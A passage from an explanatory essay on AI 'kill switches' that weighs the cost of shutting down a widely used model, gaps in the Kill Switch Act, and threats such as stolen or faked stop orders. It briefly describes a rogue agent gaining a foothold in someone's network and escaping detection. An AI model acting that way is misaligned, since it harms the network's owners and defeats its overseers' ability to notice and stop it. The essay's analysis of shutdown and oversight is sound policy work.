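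A more general problem is that essential services may depend on AI. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing a model could disrupt business operations overnight, and that using a stop switch too readily could itself cause economic harm. Stopping a single engine carries the same risks, but its operator can list the systems that depend on it and prepare a fallback for each. A model's developer may have millions of users and can't know everything they use it for.

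Suppose a fault costs $10 million a minute and takes 20 minutes to check. Under the formula for deciding when to stop, a $1 million stop is worth ordering even at a 0.5 percent chance that the fault is real. If the stop instead shuts off a widely used model and costs its customers $1 billion, the chance has to be above about 83 percent. The power to suspend one account or pattern of use may therefore be more useful than the power to shut everything down, because people can use it on much weaker evidence.

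Marlin also complains that nobody has defined who decides, how fast, or what happens after a false alarm. The Kill Switch Act partly answers this by naming the official, the grounds and the route of appeal, but its only deadline for carrying out an order is "as soon as practicable". A government order would also come too late to stop a sudden runaway, because two consultations and a formal determination could easily take longer than the 45 minutes of Knight Capital's runaway trading. A company therefore has to be able to stop fast failures itself, and an order is useful mainly when a company is slow or refuses. A single company can settle Marlin's questions in advance.

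DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that even with the law, the government would depend on private companies to cooperate. To press them to do so, the bill sets a penalty of up to $20 million for each day that a company defies an order. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it could hardly afford to refuse. The largest developers could keep refusing for longer.

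Marlin expects attackers to try to steal the switch, fake an order or hold the switch for ransom. The bill doesn't specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. Someone who stole the invoice engine's switch could only delay payments, but stealing a popular model's switch would let them interrupt every business that relies on the model.

Two further objections apply to both a model and a single engine. Marlin notes that killing an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as gaining a foothold in somebody's network, just as stopping the invoice engine doesn't recall its payments. He also calls detection the main bottleneck, because people can't shut down a system they haven't noticed. Spending caps help with both problems.

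Most of the objections are weakest when a company is stopping its own agents or rule engines, yet many companies can't do that reliably either. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. The Kill Switch Act would require nothing of most of these organisations, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would bind only federal agencies and their contractors.
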